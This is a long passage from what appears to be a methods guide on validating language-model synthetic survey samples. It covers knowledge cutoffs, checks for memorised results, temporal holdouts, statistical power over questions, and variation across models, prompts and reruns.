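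Researchers should report a model's accuracy on new questions separately from its accuracy on questions that pollsters repeat every year. This year's result for a repeated question may be newer than the model while the results of ten earlier years are in its training data. A model that copied last year's figure would do well whenever opinion had barely changed. Researchers should therefore compare the model's accuracy on repeated questions with the accuracy of predicting no change since last year.

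### Finding the real cutoff

Developers usually state a cutoff, but for this purpose the stated date can be wrong by months or even years. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) measured cutoffs by asking models about the news. The researchers started with about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, had a language model turn some into questions, and selected 1,713 questions by hand, about seven for each week. Each answer had to be something nobody could have known beforehand, such as the date of an actor's death.

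The language model that had written the questions also scored each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it matched the correct one. An algorithm then looked for dates at which a model's average score changed abruptly. Some of the results were as follows:

| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Cutoff the model gave when asked | Measured changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
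| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March 2024, June 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | September 2021 | September 2021 | September 2021, April 2022 |

A model's own answer about its cutoff is unreliable. GPT-OSS-120B's answer was two years earlier than the measured cutoff and almost three years earlier than the stated one.

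A holdout can be contaminated if a model's measured cutoff is later than its stated one. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score fell again in April 2022, so its training data apparently included some information about the months after its stated cutoff. A survey published in January 2022 would have seemed safe, even with a one-month buffer, but its results could have been in the training data. A measured cutoff earlier than the stated one is less of a problem. If GPT-OSS-120B has little information about events after September 2023, a researcher who relies on its stated cutoff of July 2024 only excludes some surveys she could perhaps have used.

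The measured date isn't a guarantee either. Pęzik and colleagues estimate the earliest probable cutoff, and a model can have trained on some later text, but not enough to answer questions about the news. Developers also train models to decline questions about recent events. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of the questions about events after December 2024, which makes it hard to tell whether its training data covered them. The researcher should use the stated cutoff or the last measured change, whichever is later, and then add the buffer. For a model whose weights anyone can download, the release date of that exact version is a firm upper limit on the cutoff. The release date is less reliable for a model that runs only on the developer's servers, because the developer can update the model.

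Many models had more than one measured change, which Pęzik and colleagues suggest may reflect separate phases of training. A model would then know a lot about one period, less about the next and almost nothing after that. But models from nine developers share a change in the second half of February 2023, and it seems unlikely that all nine ended a phase of training in the same fortnight. Perhaps the questions became harder at that point, or the web had less text suitable for training.

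### GPT-4 and 70 survey experiments

Ashokkumar and colleagues ran a large test of this kind in *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Nature, July 2026). They collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans. For example, some participants in an experiment might read a message about climate policy while others read nothing. The treatment effect is the difference between the two groups' average answers.

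The researchers gave GPT-4 the design of each study, the answer scales and profiles of imaginary participants. The profiles listed age, education, ethnicity, gender, party and ideology, according to taz's *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*. GPT-4 answered as these participants under the different conditions, and the researchers calculated the treatment effects from its answers.

The simulated effects correlated strongly with the real ones. The correlation also remained high for studies that nobody had published or posted online by GPT-4's cutoff, which is the right test of whether the results could have been in the training data. A working paper from 2024, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, had put the correlation at 0.85 overall and 0.90 for unpublished studies. Those figures come from a somewhat different set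 of data:

| | Working paper, 2024 | Nature, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 70 | 70 |
| Treatment effects | 476 | 469 |
| Participants | 105,165 | 119,330 |
| GPT-4 compared with human forecasters | As accurate or better | About as accurate as their pooled forecasts |
| Additional megastudies | 9, with 346 effects | 15, with 606 effects |

These results are good evidence that GPT-4 was not just repeating published findings. But the higher correlation for unpublished studies doesn't mean that GPT-4 predicted them better, because a correlation also depends on how much the real effects differ from one another. If the effects in the unpublished studies were spread 28% more widely, the correlation would rise from 0.85 to 0.90 even with prediction errors of the same size. The 469 effects also amount to fewer than 469 independent tests, since each experiment contributed almost seven on average.

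GPT-4 also overestimated the effects by a factor of about two, which a correlation doesn't show. Like the exaggerated effects from Park and colleagues' twins, these predictions could help a researcher choose between messages but not decide how many people to recruit. If she used them for that, she would recruit about a quarter of the people she needed. taz points out that human forecasters exaggerated the effects too. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes that GPT-4's predictions and human forecasts were more accurate combined than either was alone.

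GPT-4 was less accurate on the 15 megastudies, which each test many treatments at once, although its accuracy was still comparable to that of experts' pooled forecasts. The lower accuracy may be partly because treatments in a megastudy often have the same goal and similar effects, which makes them harder to rank. Predictions would also be most useful in this situation, because a researcher with twenty similar messages needs more help than one with an obviously good message and an obviously bad one.

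None of this shows that GPT-4 could replace an opinion poll, because it can correctly predict a treatment effect, which is the difference between two groups' averages, while getting both averages wrong. La Nueva España's *Inteligencia artificial y encuestas electorales* (2026) used the study to warn Spanish parties against predicting votes with language models. The warning is sensible, but the study did not test election forecasts. The distinction between effects and averages may also explain why Bickley reports that GPT-4 predicted treatment effects somewhat more accurately for White and Republican samples, while the errors in Pew's experiment were largest for Republicans.

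### Two smaller tests with weaker designs

Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, collected 276 papers from leading economics journals, published between 2000 and 2024. Each reported a field experiment, which measures what people do in real life, such as whether they find a job after training. For each of 1,261 conclusions, GPT models were given the real conclusion, its opposite and a statement that there was no relationship, and had to identify the real one. The best model, GPT-4o, was right 78% of the time.

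Chen, Hu and Lu found that GPT-4o, whose stated cutoff was October 2023, was more accurate on papers from 2024 than on those from any other year. They conclude that memorisation is less of a concern. However, they split the papers by publication date. Economists usually circulate a working paper well before a journal publishes it, often several years before, so most of the 2024 papers had probably been online before October 2023. One would therefore expect this result whether or not GPT-4o had memorised the working papers.

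The test also compared few papers, because the 276 papers average eleven per year. If accuracy varied between papers with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the average for eleven papers would have a standard error of 7.5 points. A better test would date each result by its first appearance anywhere, including in working papers, conference slides and press releases, and compare several years of papers on each side of the cutoff.

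Results can also leak through the prompt. Another language model, Claude, wrote the descriptions of the experiments from papers that contained the results. Chen, Hu and Lu checked the descriptions by hand and found none that gave away a conclusion. But Claude also wrote the false options, and a difference in style might have made the real ones easier to recognise.

In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) handled the dates more carefully. They had three language models infer the race of 19,998 North Carolina voters from their names, then checked the answers against the state's public voter file, which records the race people report. To test whether the models had memorised the file, they compared voters who registered before each model's cutoff with voters who registered later, leaving out the month after the cutoff.

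Claude Haiku 4.5, whose stated cutoff was July 2025, was right for 82.6% of the earlier voters and 81.5% of the 675 later ones. The 95% interval for the difference ran from a drop of 5.0 points to a gain of 2.7. The other two models did slightly better on the later voters. For one of them, Qwen 2.5, the researchers cautiously used the release date as the cutoff.

This is fairly good evidence that Haiku wasn't simply recalling people from a memorised voter file, though a drop of a few points remains possible. These percentages cover only the names Haiku labelled, about half of all the voters. If it left more of the difficult names unlabelled among the later voters, that could have hidden a drop.

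A more important limit is that the test used new people but an old task. Pipal and colleagues acknowledge that it can't rule out that the models had learned general associations between names and race. A classifier should learn those associations, but the equivalent test for a synthetic sample would be to ask new respondents an old question. A model that had memorised that 60% of Americans support a policy would do just as well with the new respondents as with the old ones, so the researcher needs new questions to test for memorisation.

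### Questions are the sample

Suppose a researcher has 40 questions from before the cutoff and 20 from after it, each answered by 1,000 people. The synthetic shares are off by an average of 6 points on the older questions and 9 points on the newer ones. Within each set, the errors vary from question to question with a standard deviation of 5 points. The standard error of the 3-point difference is

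5 × √(1/40 + 1/20) ≈ 1.4 points,

and the 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 5.7. The model probably does worse on newer questions, but the researcher can't say whether the difference is trivial or large.

She wants to know how the model will do on other new questions, and she has seen it answer only 20, so her sample is those 20 questions rather than the 60,000 individual answers. If she mistakenly used the individual answers as her sample, she would get a standard error of about 0.4 and an interval from 2.2 to 3.8. Interviewing ten times as many people would make each human share more precise, but it would hardly reduce the differences between questions.

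To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points, she would need about 44 new questions and 44 old ones. To detect a difference of 2 points, she would need about 98 of each. If she keeps only 20 new questions, the standard error can't fall below 1.1 points, no matter how many old ones she adds.

Twenty similar questions may provide less evidence than 20 unrelated ones, because a model that misjudges one question about immigration will often misjudge the next in the same direction. If both sets consist of groups of five related questions, and errors within a group have a correlation of 0.3, the standard error rises to about 2.0 and the interval includes zero. It is therefore usually better to test ten questions on ten different topics than twenty on a single topic.

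If the researcher only wants to decide whether to use the model for a new survey, the most relevant figure is the 9-point error on the newer questions (95% interval about 6.7 to 11.3). She should expect an error of about that size, whatever the reason for the difference.

### When newer questions are harder

A larger error on newer questions doesn't prove that the model had memorised the older results. The newer questions may be harder to predict. Pollsters ask about whatever is in the news, and people's views on an unfamiliar subject may not follow party or age as closely as their views on abortion do. Opinion may also have changed since the model's training cutoff. During Pew's experiment, for example, Americans' approval of Trump fell but the synthetic figure stayed the same.

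A second model with a later cutoff can help. Suppose model A's training data ended between the two sets of questions, while model B's ended after both sets of results were public. B is newer and may be better at everything, so the researcher should compare how much each model's error rises from the older questions to the newer ones:

| Average error (points) | 40 older questions | 20 newer questions | Rise |
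|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Model B, if the newer questions are harder | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Model B, if the cutoff is the reason | 5 | 5 | 0 |

If B's error also rises by 3 points, A's rise is probably due mainly to harder questions, not its cutoff. The February 2023 drop that many models share in the news test is suspicious for the same reason. Because both models answer the same questions, much of the variation between questions cancels out, which makes the comparison more precise. If the gap between the two models' errors has a standard deviation of 3 points across questions, the standard error of the difference between the two rises is about 0.8 points instead of 1.4.

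If B's error doesn't rise, B may have memorised the newer results, or it may have learned about events that changed people's minds. Surveys conducted before A's cutoff but published after it can help separate these explanations. If A does as well on them as on the older questions, it doesn't seem to need memorised results, and its errors on the newest surveys more likely come from out-of-date knowledge. If A does much worse on them, memorisation becomes more likely.

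Questions asked both before and after A's cutoff can also help show whether its errors come from outdated knowledge. If support for a policy fell from 60% to 50% after the cutoff and A puts it at 59%, A's knowledge is probably out of date. If A instead puts it at 35%, the fall can't explain the error. This check works only for questions where opinion has changed by much more than the surveys' margins of error.

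### How long a holdout stays valid

A temporal holdout is valid for a particular version of a model. If the researcher has downloaded the weights, the holdout stays valid for as long as she uses them without further training. The developer of a hosted model may change or withdraw it, so a researcher who uses one should record the exact version and the date of every run. The result also becomes less informative about current questions over time, because public opinion keeps changing.

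A holdout can become useless for the next model within months. By the dates Pęzik and colleagues list, Claude Sonnet 4 came out about four months after its stated cutoff and GPT-OSS-120B about thirteen months after. Survey results published today could therefore be in the training data of a model released early next year. The experiments in Ashokkumar and colleagues' collection that were unpublished at GPT-4's cutoff were a fair test of GPT-4, but a model trained after their results came out would have to be tested on new ones.

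A holdout lasts longer if the human results stay private. The researcher can send the model the questions and profiles without the answers she is trying to predict, and she should choose account settings that stop the developer from training on her prompts. She could also publish only half of her new questions and save the rest for testing the next model.

A holdout also loses value each time someone uses it to improve the configuration. Suppose the researcher tries ten equally good prompts on her 20 new questions and reports the best one. If the prompts' average errors varied independently, the winner would look about 1.7 points better than it is. In practice, the prompts would tend to fail on the same questions, so the apparent advantage would be smaller, but still due to chance. She should choose the prompt on older questions and use the new ones once. If she has no new questions left,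 she has to look for direct signs that the model has memorised the results.

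## Checking whether the model has memorised the results

Often the only human data available is older than the model. For example, a company that wants to know what parents think of phone bans in schools may have nothing newer than a well-known survey from 2022. If its synthetic sample matches that survey, the company can look for signs that the model is repeating the published results. Such signs would discredit the match, but the model may have memorised the results even if the company finds none.

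Few researchers have tried to separate the two. Hullman and colleagues cite a review by Anthis and colleagues of 53 studies that compared language models with human participants. Only one of those studies, the working paper by Hewitt and colleagues, tested a model on new scenarios and compared its predictions with human forecasts of the same results.

### What may have leaked

Leakage can involve four different things, and each can make a different check look better than it should:

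| In the training data | What it can inflate | What it can't supply |
|---|---|---|
| The questionnaire | Consistency between related questions, factor structure | How many people chose each answer |
| The published percentages | Shares, and any group differences in the published tables | Individual answers, unpublished breakdowns |
| The respondent-level file | Everything, including individual answers and correlations | – |
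| The paper's conclusion | The direction and significance of effects | Exact shares |

Questionnaires probably leak into training data most often, because researchers publish and reuse them. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) examined 21 models and four widely used psychological questionnaires. The models could reproduce the questions, score the answers and adjust their own answers to reach a target score. A model that can identify the five questions that measure conscientiousness can answer all five alike, which raises Cronbach's alpha even if the model has learned nothing about how people answer.

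A leaked respondent-level file would undermine the validation most, but a model would have to memorise long rows of codes to benefit fully. It could get the direction of an effect right from much less, such as one press release saying that a message raised support for a policy.

If only the published percentages have leaked into the model's training data, the researcher can test the model on unpublished figures calculated from the old data file. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (Doudkin, 2026) did this for three narrow groups in an American survey, each defined by gender, age, region and education. Using the national figures as estimates for each group would have given an average error of 7 points, and neither personas nor direct questions to the model did any better. Three groups are too few to settle much, but the method costs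 almost nothing.

### Why skill and recall look the same

In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked GPT-4o for past economic figures, giving it only the series name and date. Its figures for the American unemployment rate were off by an average of 0.03 percentage points for months before its stated knowledge cutoff of October 2023, and by 0.26 points for the 17 months after.

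A model's "forecast" of one of the earlier figures therefore wouldn't show whether it can predict. A correct answer could come from reasoning or memory, and a wrong one could mean that the model lacks skill or that it knows the answer but is playing someone who doesn't. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that, once a model has seen an outcome, no one can tell from its outputs what it would have predicted without seeing it. They add that any recall a test detects is only a lower bound on what the model remembers, because a different prompt might bring out more.

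The proof applies to surveys too, but models may recall less of them, because most survey percentages appear in one report and a few news articles, while the unemployment rate appears on thousands of web pages. The proof also concerns what a researcher can establish for certain, and an output compatible with both explanations can still be much more likely under one of them. For example, a model that misses every published share by nine points probably isn't recalling them.

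### The no-leakage condition

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, work out when a model's average error on a test is a fair estimate of its error on the whole population of questions the researcher cares about. For each question r, let D be 1 if she tests it and 0 if she doesn't, let T record whether the question was in the training data, and let ℓ be the model's error. The test is fair if

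E[ Σ D × (P(T | D = 1) / P(T) − 1) × ℓ ] = 0, summed over all the questions.

The ratio compares two probabilities that a question has its actual status, in or out of the training data. The numerator takes into account that the researcher chose the question, and the denominator doesn't. Her choosing a question must not make it more or less likely to have leaked, or at least any such link must be unrelated to the model's errors.

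Suppose there are 1,000 possible questions and the results of 200 have leaked. The model is off by 3 points on those and by 10 points on the rest, so its true average error is 8.6. The researcher needs human benchmarks, so she picks well-known surveys, and 80% of her questions turn out to be leaked ones. The ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4 for a leaked question and 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for any other. The bias is then

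0.2 × (4 − 1) × 3 + 0.8 × (0.25 − 1) × 10 = −4.2 points,

and she will report an error of 4.4 points, about half the true one.

Questions newer than the model meet the condition. Ludwig and colleagues point out that confidential documents do too, so a company can use old surveys that it has never published or pasted into a chatbot.

### Asking the model to recite

To test whether the model saw the questionnaire in training, the researcher gives it the first half of each question and asks it to complete the text word for word, at a temperature of zero. She does the same with her own questions, written in a similar style, because almost anyone could finish "How satisfied or dissatisfied are you with the way democracy…" without having seen it before. If the model correctly completes many more of the published questions than of hers, it has very likely trained on them.

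Ludwig and colleagues ran a completion test on GPT-4o with descriptions of 10,000 bills introduced in the US Congress between 1973 and 2016. It completed 344 of them exactly, so there does seem to be leakage. GPT-4o also predicted from the descriptions whether bills would pass the House of Representatives, and was right 91.2% of the time. Ludwig and colleagues attribute this accuracy to leakage, but it hardly needs explaining, because only 7.4% of the bills passed and predicting failure every time would have been right 92.6% of the time.

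A model that can reproduce a questionnaire hasn't necessarily memorised people's answers to it. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, models reproduced at most 4.7% of the questions word for word, and the share they reproduced was unrelated to how well their answers matched those of the Lithuanian employees. A model's failure to complete a text doesn't rule out contamination, because a model can benefit from training text it can't reproduce.

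*A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a variant in which the researcher hides part of a test question, such as an answer option, and asks the model to guess it. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) used this method on a popular set of exam questions and flagged an average of 72.5% as memorised across six models, counting partial matches. Hiding an option works less well for surveys, because a model that has read "very satisfied" and "not at all satisfied" can easily guess "somewhat satisfied".

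The researcher asks the model directly for a published result, such as the percentage of parents who supported a ban in the 2022 survey, naming the survey and date but including no persona. If the model gives the right figure for question after question, its persona-based estimates for those questions are worthless as evidence that it can simulate respondents. If it refuses, she has learned little. Doudkin's models declined to provide published tables, but he notes that they could still have started from remembered figures and adjusted them.

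She should also ask the model to estimate the share of all parents who support a ban, without mentioning a survey, and compare this with the persona-based estimate. Doudkin compared the two methods on three lists of questions that let people choose several options. Over nine comparisons, the direct estimates were off by 6.3 points on average and panels of up to 500 personas by 12.4. When each persona instead gave a probability for every option, the average error fell to 5.3 points, and the personas beat the direct estimate in four of the nine comparisons. A good direct estimate doesn't prove recall, since a well-informed person could also make one. But if a single question gets as close to the published totals as 500 personas do, the personas' match with those totals isn't evidence that the model is simulating anybody.

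A very close match can also suggest memorisation. Sampling error alone would typically put even a perfect synthetic sample about 1.3 points away from a survey of 1,000 people. If the synthetic shares differ from the published ones by only 0.4 points on average across 50 questions, the model has almost certainly memorised the results, because it can't predict sampling error.

### Changing the question

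*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* found that most models became less accurate when exam questions were paraphrased, and less accurate still when the wording referred to the subject only indirectly. In law and ethics, accuracy fell by 20 percentage points. Rewording an exam question doesn't change its correct answer, so a fall like this suggests memorisation.

Survey questions are harder to test this way. Rewording can change people's answers as well as the model's, and a model that has learned "61% support a ban" can apply the figure to any wording. Reordering the options has a similar weakness, and a change in the model's answers may only show that it favours options in a certain position.

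Reversing the question is more informative. If 61% of parents agree that schools should ban phones, far fewer should agree that schools should allow them. If agreement in the synthetic sample stays near 61%, the model is either failing to account for the reversal or repeating a figure associated with the topic, and the sample is unreliable either way. If agreement falls, the answers reflect the reversed wording, but the model may still have derived them from the published figure.

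The researcher can also change the facts so that the published answer becomes wrong. Suppose a survey asked about a tax that would cost each household $10 a month. At $200 a month, the tax should lose most of its support. If support in the synthetic sample hardly changes, the model isn't using the description. A sharp fall shows that the model is using the description, but its answer at $10 could still be memorised.

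Finally, she can remove the name of the country or the study. If the errors grow, the model was using the name, but it could have been drawing on ordinary knowledge of the country rather than memorised results. If nothing changes, the model may have identified the country anyway. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed names, numbers, places and dates from the opening statements of company earnings calls. GPT-4o still identified the company in every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft. It also identified the furniture company Ethan Allen, and the correct quarter and year, from remarks about production delays and shipments.

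### Telling the model to forget

Another common precaution is to instruct the model to ignore everything after a certain date. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use nothing from after 2010 and asked whether American economic growth had exceeded 2.5% in each quarter. It was right for 97.6% of quarters before 2010 and 98.0% of quarters afterwards. For quarters after its actual training cutoff, it was right only 40% of the time, though there were only about five of them.

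*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested such instructions more systematically on DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o. It used three kinds of question:

| What the model had to disregard | Questions | Example | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later facts | 675 | Who is president, as of 2022? | 82.5% |
| Later meanings of words | 303 | What does "TikTok" mean, as of 2010? | 70.0% |
| Later events that affected the answer | 689 | When will the Tokyo Olympics take place, as of 2018? | 19.2% |

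On the last example, a model that ignored the pandemic would answer 2020, the planned year, instead of 2021. Models that reason before answering did better on such questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 70% of the time and OpenAI's o3 about half the time. Survey simulation is most like this last kind of question, because the prompt rarely mentions the events that shaped people's opinions.

Even the successes don't show that a model has forgotten anything. An answer counted as a success in the study if it changed in the right direction, and a model can change its answer while its weights stay the same. When Ludwig and colleagues added a date restriction to their completion test, GPT-4o still completed 330 bill descriptions exactly, down from 344. The number of exact completions for financial headlines rose from 60 to 73. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) responds to such failures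 by trying to measure the bias instead of removing it.

### The climate-opinion study

*Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) is the most ambitious attempt to rule out recall in an opinion survey. It used a 2021–2022 survey that asked almost 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1% of their income to fight global warming, and what share of people in their country they thought would. Worldwide, 69% were willing, but people believed that only 43% were.

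Four models estimated what people in each country believed about others. Some prompts gave only the country's name, and others added facts such as average age, national income and the share of people who were willing themselves. The survey results appeared in a paper in February 2024 and on a website in April 2024, so Powdthavee and Geiger tested whether the models were recalling them. They removed facts one group at a time (ablation) and replaced facts with false ones (perturbation). They also set out what to expect if the models were only recalling the results, and checked whether those expectations were wrong (falsification). The errors below are in percentage points.

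| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 4 Maverick | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated cutoff | July 2024 | August 2024 | October 2023 | January 2025 |
| Error with the name only | 7.56 | 8.12 | 8.99 | 13.0 |
| Error with the name and people's own willingness | 5.35 | 5.35 | 13.82 | 14.89 |
| Extra error after reversing willingness | 0.80 | 1.58 | 5.30 | 3.81 |
| Average gap between willingness and belief (survey: 28.7) | 27.3 | 24.0 | 15.4 | 14.2 |

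Leaving out willingness raised Claude's error by 1.50 points and Llama's by 2.20. Swapping the names of rich and poor countries but keeping the other facts in place changed the errors by less than a point. Powdthavee and Geiger conclude that the models mostly reasoned from the facts in the prompt. They argue that if the models had only recalled the results, their figures would have been nearly exact, and Gemini, the most recently trained model, would have done best.

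This is fairly good evidence that the models weren't reproducing a memorised table of countries. The study's regression results imply that guessing the world average for every country would give an error of about 7.5 points, so even Claude's estimates from names alone contained little information about particular countries.

The evidence that the models reasoned from willingness is weaker. The researchers reversed the willingness figures, telling the models that only 15% of people were fully willing in countries where most were, and that 75% were in countries where most weren't. Relying on these figures would have produced enormous errors, but Claude's error rose by only 0.80 points, which wasn't statistically significant, and both Claude and Llama did better with false figures than with none. Perhaps they disregarded figures that didn't fit what they knew about the country, whether that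 knowledge was general or came from the survey. But then swapping the names should have mattered more, unless they recognised the country from the other facts, so it isn't clear what Claude was relying on.

The tests also can't rule out that the models were trained on the paper's conclusion. A model trained on the finding that 69% of people are willing but people believe 43% are could get the average gap about right without any country's figures in its training data. Claude and Llama, whose cutoffs were after publication, came close to the true gap, while GPT-4o mini, whose cutoff was before it, estimated about half the gap. But Gemini had the latest cutoff and did no better than GPT-4o mini, so the pattern is at most suggestive of a leak. The study's discussion wrongly lists GPT-4o mini among the models trained after publication, so it doesn't make this comparison.

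The study also found smaller errors in countries with more internet users. This is equally consistent with inference and partial recall, because more text about a country would help a model do either. Powdthavee and Geiger acknowledge that they can't fully rule out recall. They also tested the models on 24 American climate questions from three sources, one of which appeared in 2025, after every model's training cutoff. Reporting the errors on that source separately would have provided a small temporal holdout, and probably better evidence than more changes to the prompts.

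### Looking for traces of the training data

Membership tests use the probabilities a model assigns to the tokens in a text to estimate whether it was trained on that text. The simplest version averages the tokens' log probabilities and treats a high average as a sign of training. Another uses only the least likely tokens, because a model that wasn't trained on the text should give some of them very low probabilities. Both require token probabilities, which developers of hosted models don't always provide.

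Membership tests, which estimate whether a text was in a model's training data, are unreliable. A model will assign a high probability to "strongly agree, somewhat agree" whether or not it has seen the survey, because the phrase is common. Comparing old texts with new ones doesn't solve this, since newer texts also differ in their subjects and wording. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026), which covers the limits of membership tests in financial forecasting, cites a review whose title describes research on these tests as "rushing nowhere".

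A better version compares the real table of results with 99 copies that have slightly different percentages. If the model hasn't seen the table and the copies are as plausible as the real one, the real one has a 1% chance of ranking first. A high rank for table after table would be strong evidence of leakage. A middling rank would show only that the model hadn't memorised the table in that form.

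Some developers publish their training data, so a researcher can search it for the questions, the percentages and the name of the survey. A match proves that the model was trained on that text, but not that it memorised it. Finding nothing is more reassuring than any test on a closed model, but the search should include paraphrases, since a newspaper may have written "six in ten parents" instead of 61%. If an open model that wasn't trained on the results matches the old survey about as well as a closed model does, memorisation isn't needed to explain the closed model's success. If the open model does worse, that doesn't show the closed model memorised the results, because the open model may just be weaker.

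### Drawing the questions at random

Even when some of the material has leaked, a researcher can get a valid estimate by defining a complete, finite set of scenarios and drawing the ones to test at random. Leaked scenarios are then as likely to be drawn as any others, so P(T | D = 1) equals P(T), and the bias in Ludwig and colleagues' formula disappears.

Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, started from a game in which each player asks for a sum of money and earns a bonus for asking for exactly one unit less than the opponent. They varied the range of sums, the bonus and other rules to create 883,320 games, then drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people each play one of them.

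Months earlier, Manning and Horton had used data from the original game to choose prompts that gave GPT-4o different levels of strategic reasoning. In the average new game, GPT-4o with these prompts assigned 1.54 times as much probability to people's actual choices as it did without them, and 1.38 times as much as a standard game-theoretic prediction did. Because Manning and Horton drew the new games at random from a set of 883,320, their confidence intervals apply to the whole set. If a few of the games were in the training data, they would reduce the average error in both the sample and the full set.

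The guarantee covers only the set of questions the researcher defined. In the example with 1,000 questions, a random sample would correctly give an average error of 8.6 points. But no results can have leaked for a company's new question, so the company should expect an error of 10 points. Similarly, if the researcher samples at random from an archive of famous surveys, nearly all of which have leaked, the estimate will be accurate only for famous surveys.

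The method also needs human answers to the scenarios she draws. With older data, it works best if the original researchers varied the scenarios at random, as in studies that ask people to choose between imaginary job applicants or political candidates.

### When recall is harmless

Whether recall matters depends on the task. Lopez-Lira and colleagues suggest asking whether an analyst's answer would change if she knew what happened later. It wouldn't if she were counting words, identifying the language of a text or extracting names and dates, but it could if she were judging the tone of an article. An article about the housing market in 2007 might have seemed optimistic at the time, but a model trained on accounts of the 2008 financial crisis may label it negative. A researcher who uses a model to code old survey comments can therefore trust it more to extract the names of banks people mentioned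 than to judge how worried they sounded.

Having the questionnaire in the model's training data does little harm if a researcher only wants to check it for dead ends or confusing instructions. Memorised results don't matter either if she has the human answers to every question she cares about and only wants to describe how closely the model reproduces them. Ludwig and colleagues make the same exception for a researcher who has collected a complete set of documents. She can describe the model's performance on that set, but she can't use that performance to predict how the model will do on a question outside the set.

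## Repeating the test across model versions, prompts and settings

When a synthetic sample passes validation, the result applies only to the model version, prompt and settings that were tested. By next year the developer may have released a new version, and someone else may have rewritten the prompt. A researcher therefore needs to know how much her result depends on choices that she or the developer could easily have made differently.

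### Four kinds of repeatability

Four changes can alter a synthetic sample, and each needs its own test. The profiles and questions should stay the same throughout, so that any difference comes from the configuration.

| What changes | How to test it | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Run the same configuration about ten times | Standard deviation of each share; percentage of respondents whose answers change |
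| Model version | Run the old and new versions side by side | Change in each share and in the error against the human benchmark |
| Model | Run models from several developers with the same prompt | Each model's error; standard deviation between models |
| Prompt or settings | Run several prompts and settings that another researcher might reasonably have chosen | Standard deviation between them; the best and worst errors |

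Researchers shouldn't expect identical output from a rerun, even when nothing has changed. For models that label texts, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, count a repetition as successful if it falls within a range set in advance, such as two standard deviations either side of the original average. Consistency isn't enough either. In their own reruns, the model Gemma 4 was very consistent but not very accurate at labelling political advertisements, scoring 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144 on a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1.

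The share of respondents giving each answer can also stay the same while individual answers change. If 50 of 1,000 synthetic respondents switch from yes to no and another 50 switch from no to yes, overall support stays the same, but differences between small groups might change.

Setting the temperature to zero makes a model look more certain than it is. The model picks its most likely token every time, which hides the variation that a higher temperature would reveal (Messing, 2026, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*). A temperature of zero also doesn't guarantee identical runs. Messing cites work by Yuan and colleagues in which differences in computing infrastructure alone made accuracy vary with a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points.

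Refusals also need care, because a model that always refuses would otherwise seem perfectly stable. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) records the variation between runs as undefined, not zero, when a model gives fewer than two valid answers. It runs one prompt ten times to measure that variation, and uses 30 versions of the prompt to measure the effect of wording. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026), which tested answers to questions about bird flu, ran each reworded prompt 30 times, which makes it possible to separate the effect of wording from chance.

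### Splitting the variation

Suppose a researcher runs four prompts five times each and gets average support for a policy of 52%, 55%, 57% and 60%. Repeated runs of the same prompt vary with a standard deviation of 3 points. The variance of the four averages is 11.3, of which variation between runs contributes 3²/5 = 1.8. The remaining 9.5 comes from differences between the prompts, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.1 points.

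With several models and versions, software can estimate all the components together using a mixed model, a regression that gives each source of variation its own variance. Messing recommends estimating them from a small pilot. If the researcher runs M models, K versions of each and V prompts in every combination, R times each, a simplified form of his formula for the variance of the average share is

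σ²(model)/M + σ²(version)/(M × K) + σ²(prompt)/V + σ²(run)/(M × K × V × R).

This version leaves out combined effects, such as a prompt that works well with only one model, so the pilot should check for those.

Suppose the standard deviations are 6 points between models, 3 between versions, 4 between prompts and 1 between runs. For a single synthetic sample, the variances add up to 62, which gives a standard deviation of 7.9 points. Models account for 58% of that variance, prompts for 26%, versions for 15% and reruns for 2%. Averaging 100 runs of the same configuration would reduce the standard deviation only to 7.8 points, but a researcher who looked only at the spread between those runs would report a standard error of 0.1. Running the same four prompts once on each of two versions of three models takes 24 samples, and averaging them reduces the standard deviation to 4.2 points. None of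 these figures includes error that all the configurations share, which only human data can reveal.

Published estimates of these components disagree, partly because they depend on what each study varied. *Stable Personas* (2026) attributes about 90% of the variation in its scores to the persona, at most 2.6% to the model and less than 1% to the prompt. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026), which simulated groups, personas alone explained 6% to 9%, and the choice of model explained another 6% to 30.5% beyond what persona and run explained. *Stable Personas* compared personas of very different intensity, so the persona was almost certain to account for a large share. A researcher can't assume that either set of percentages applies to her own survey.

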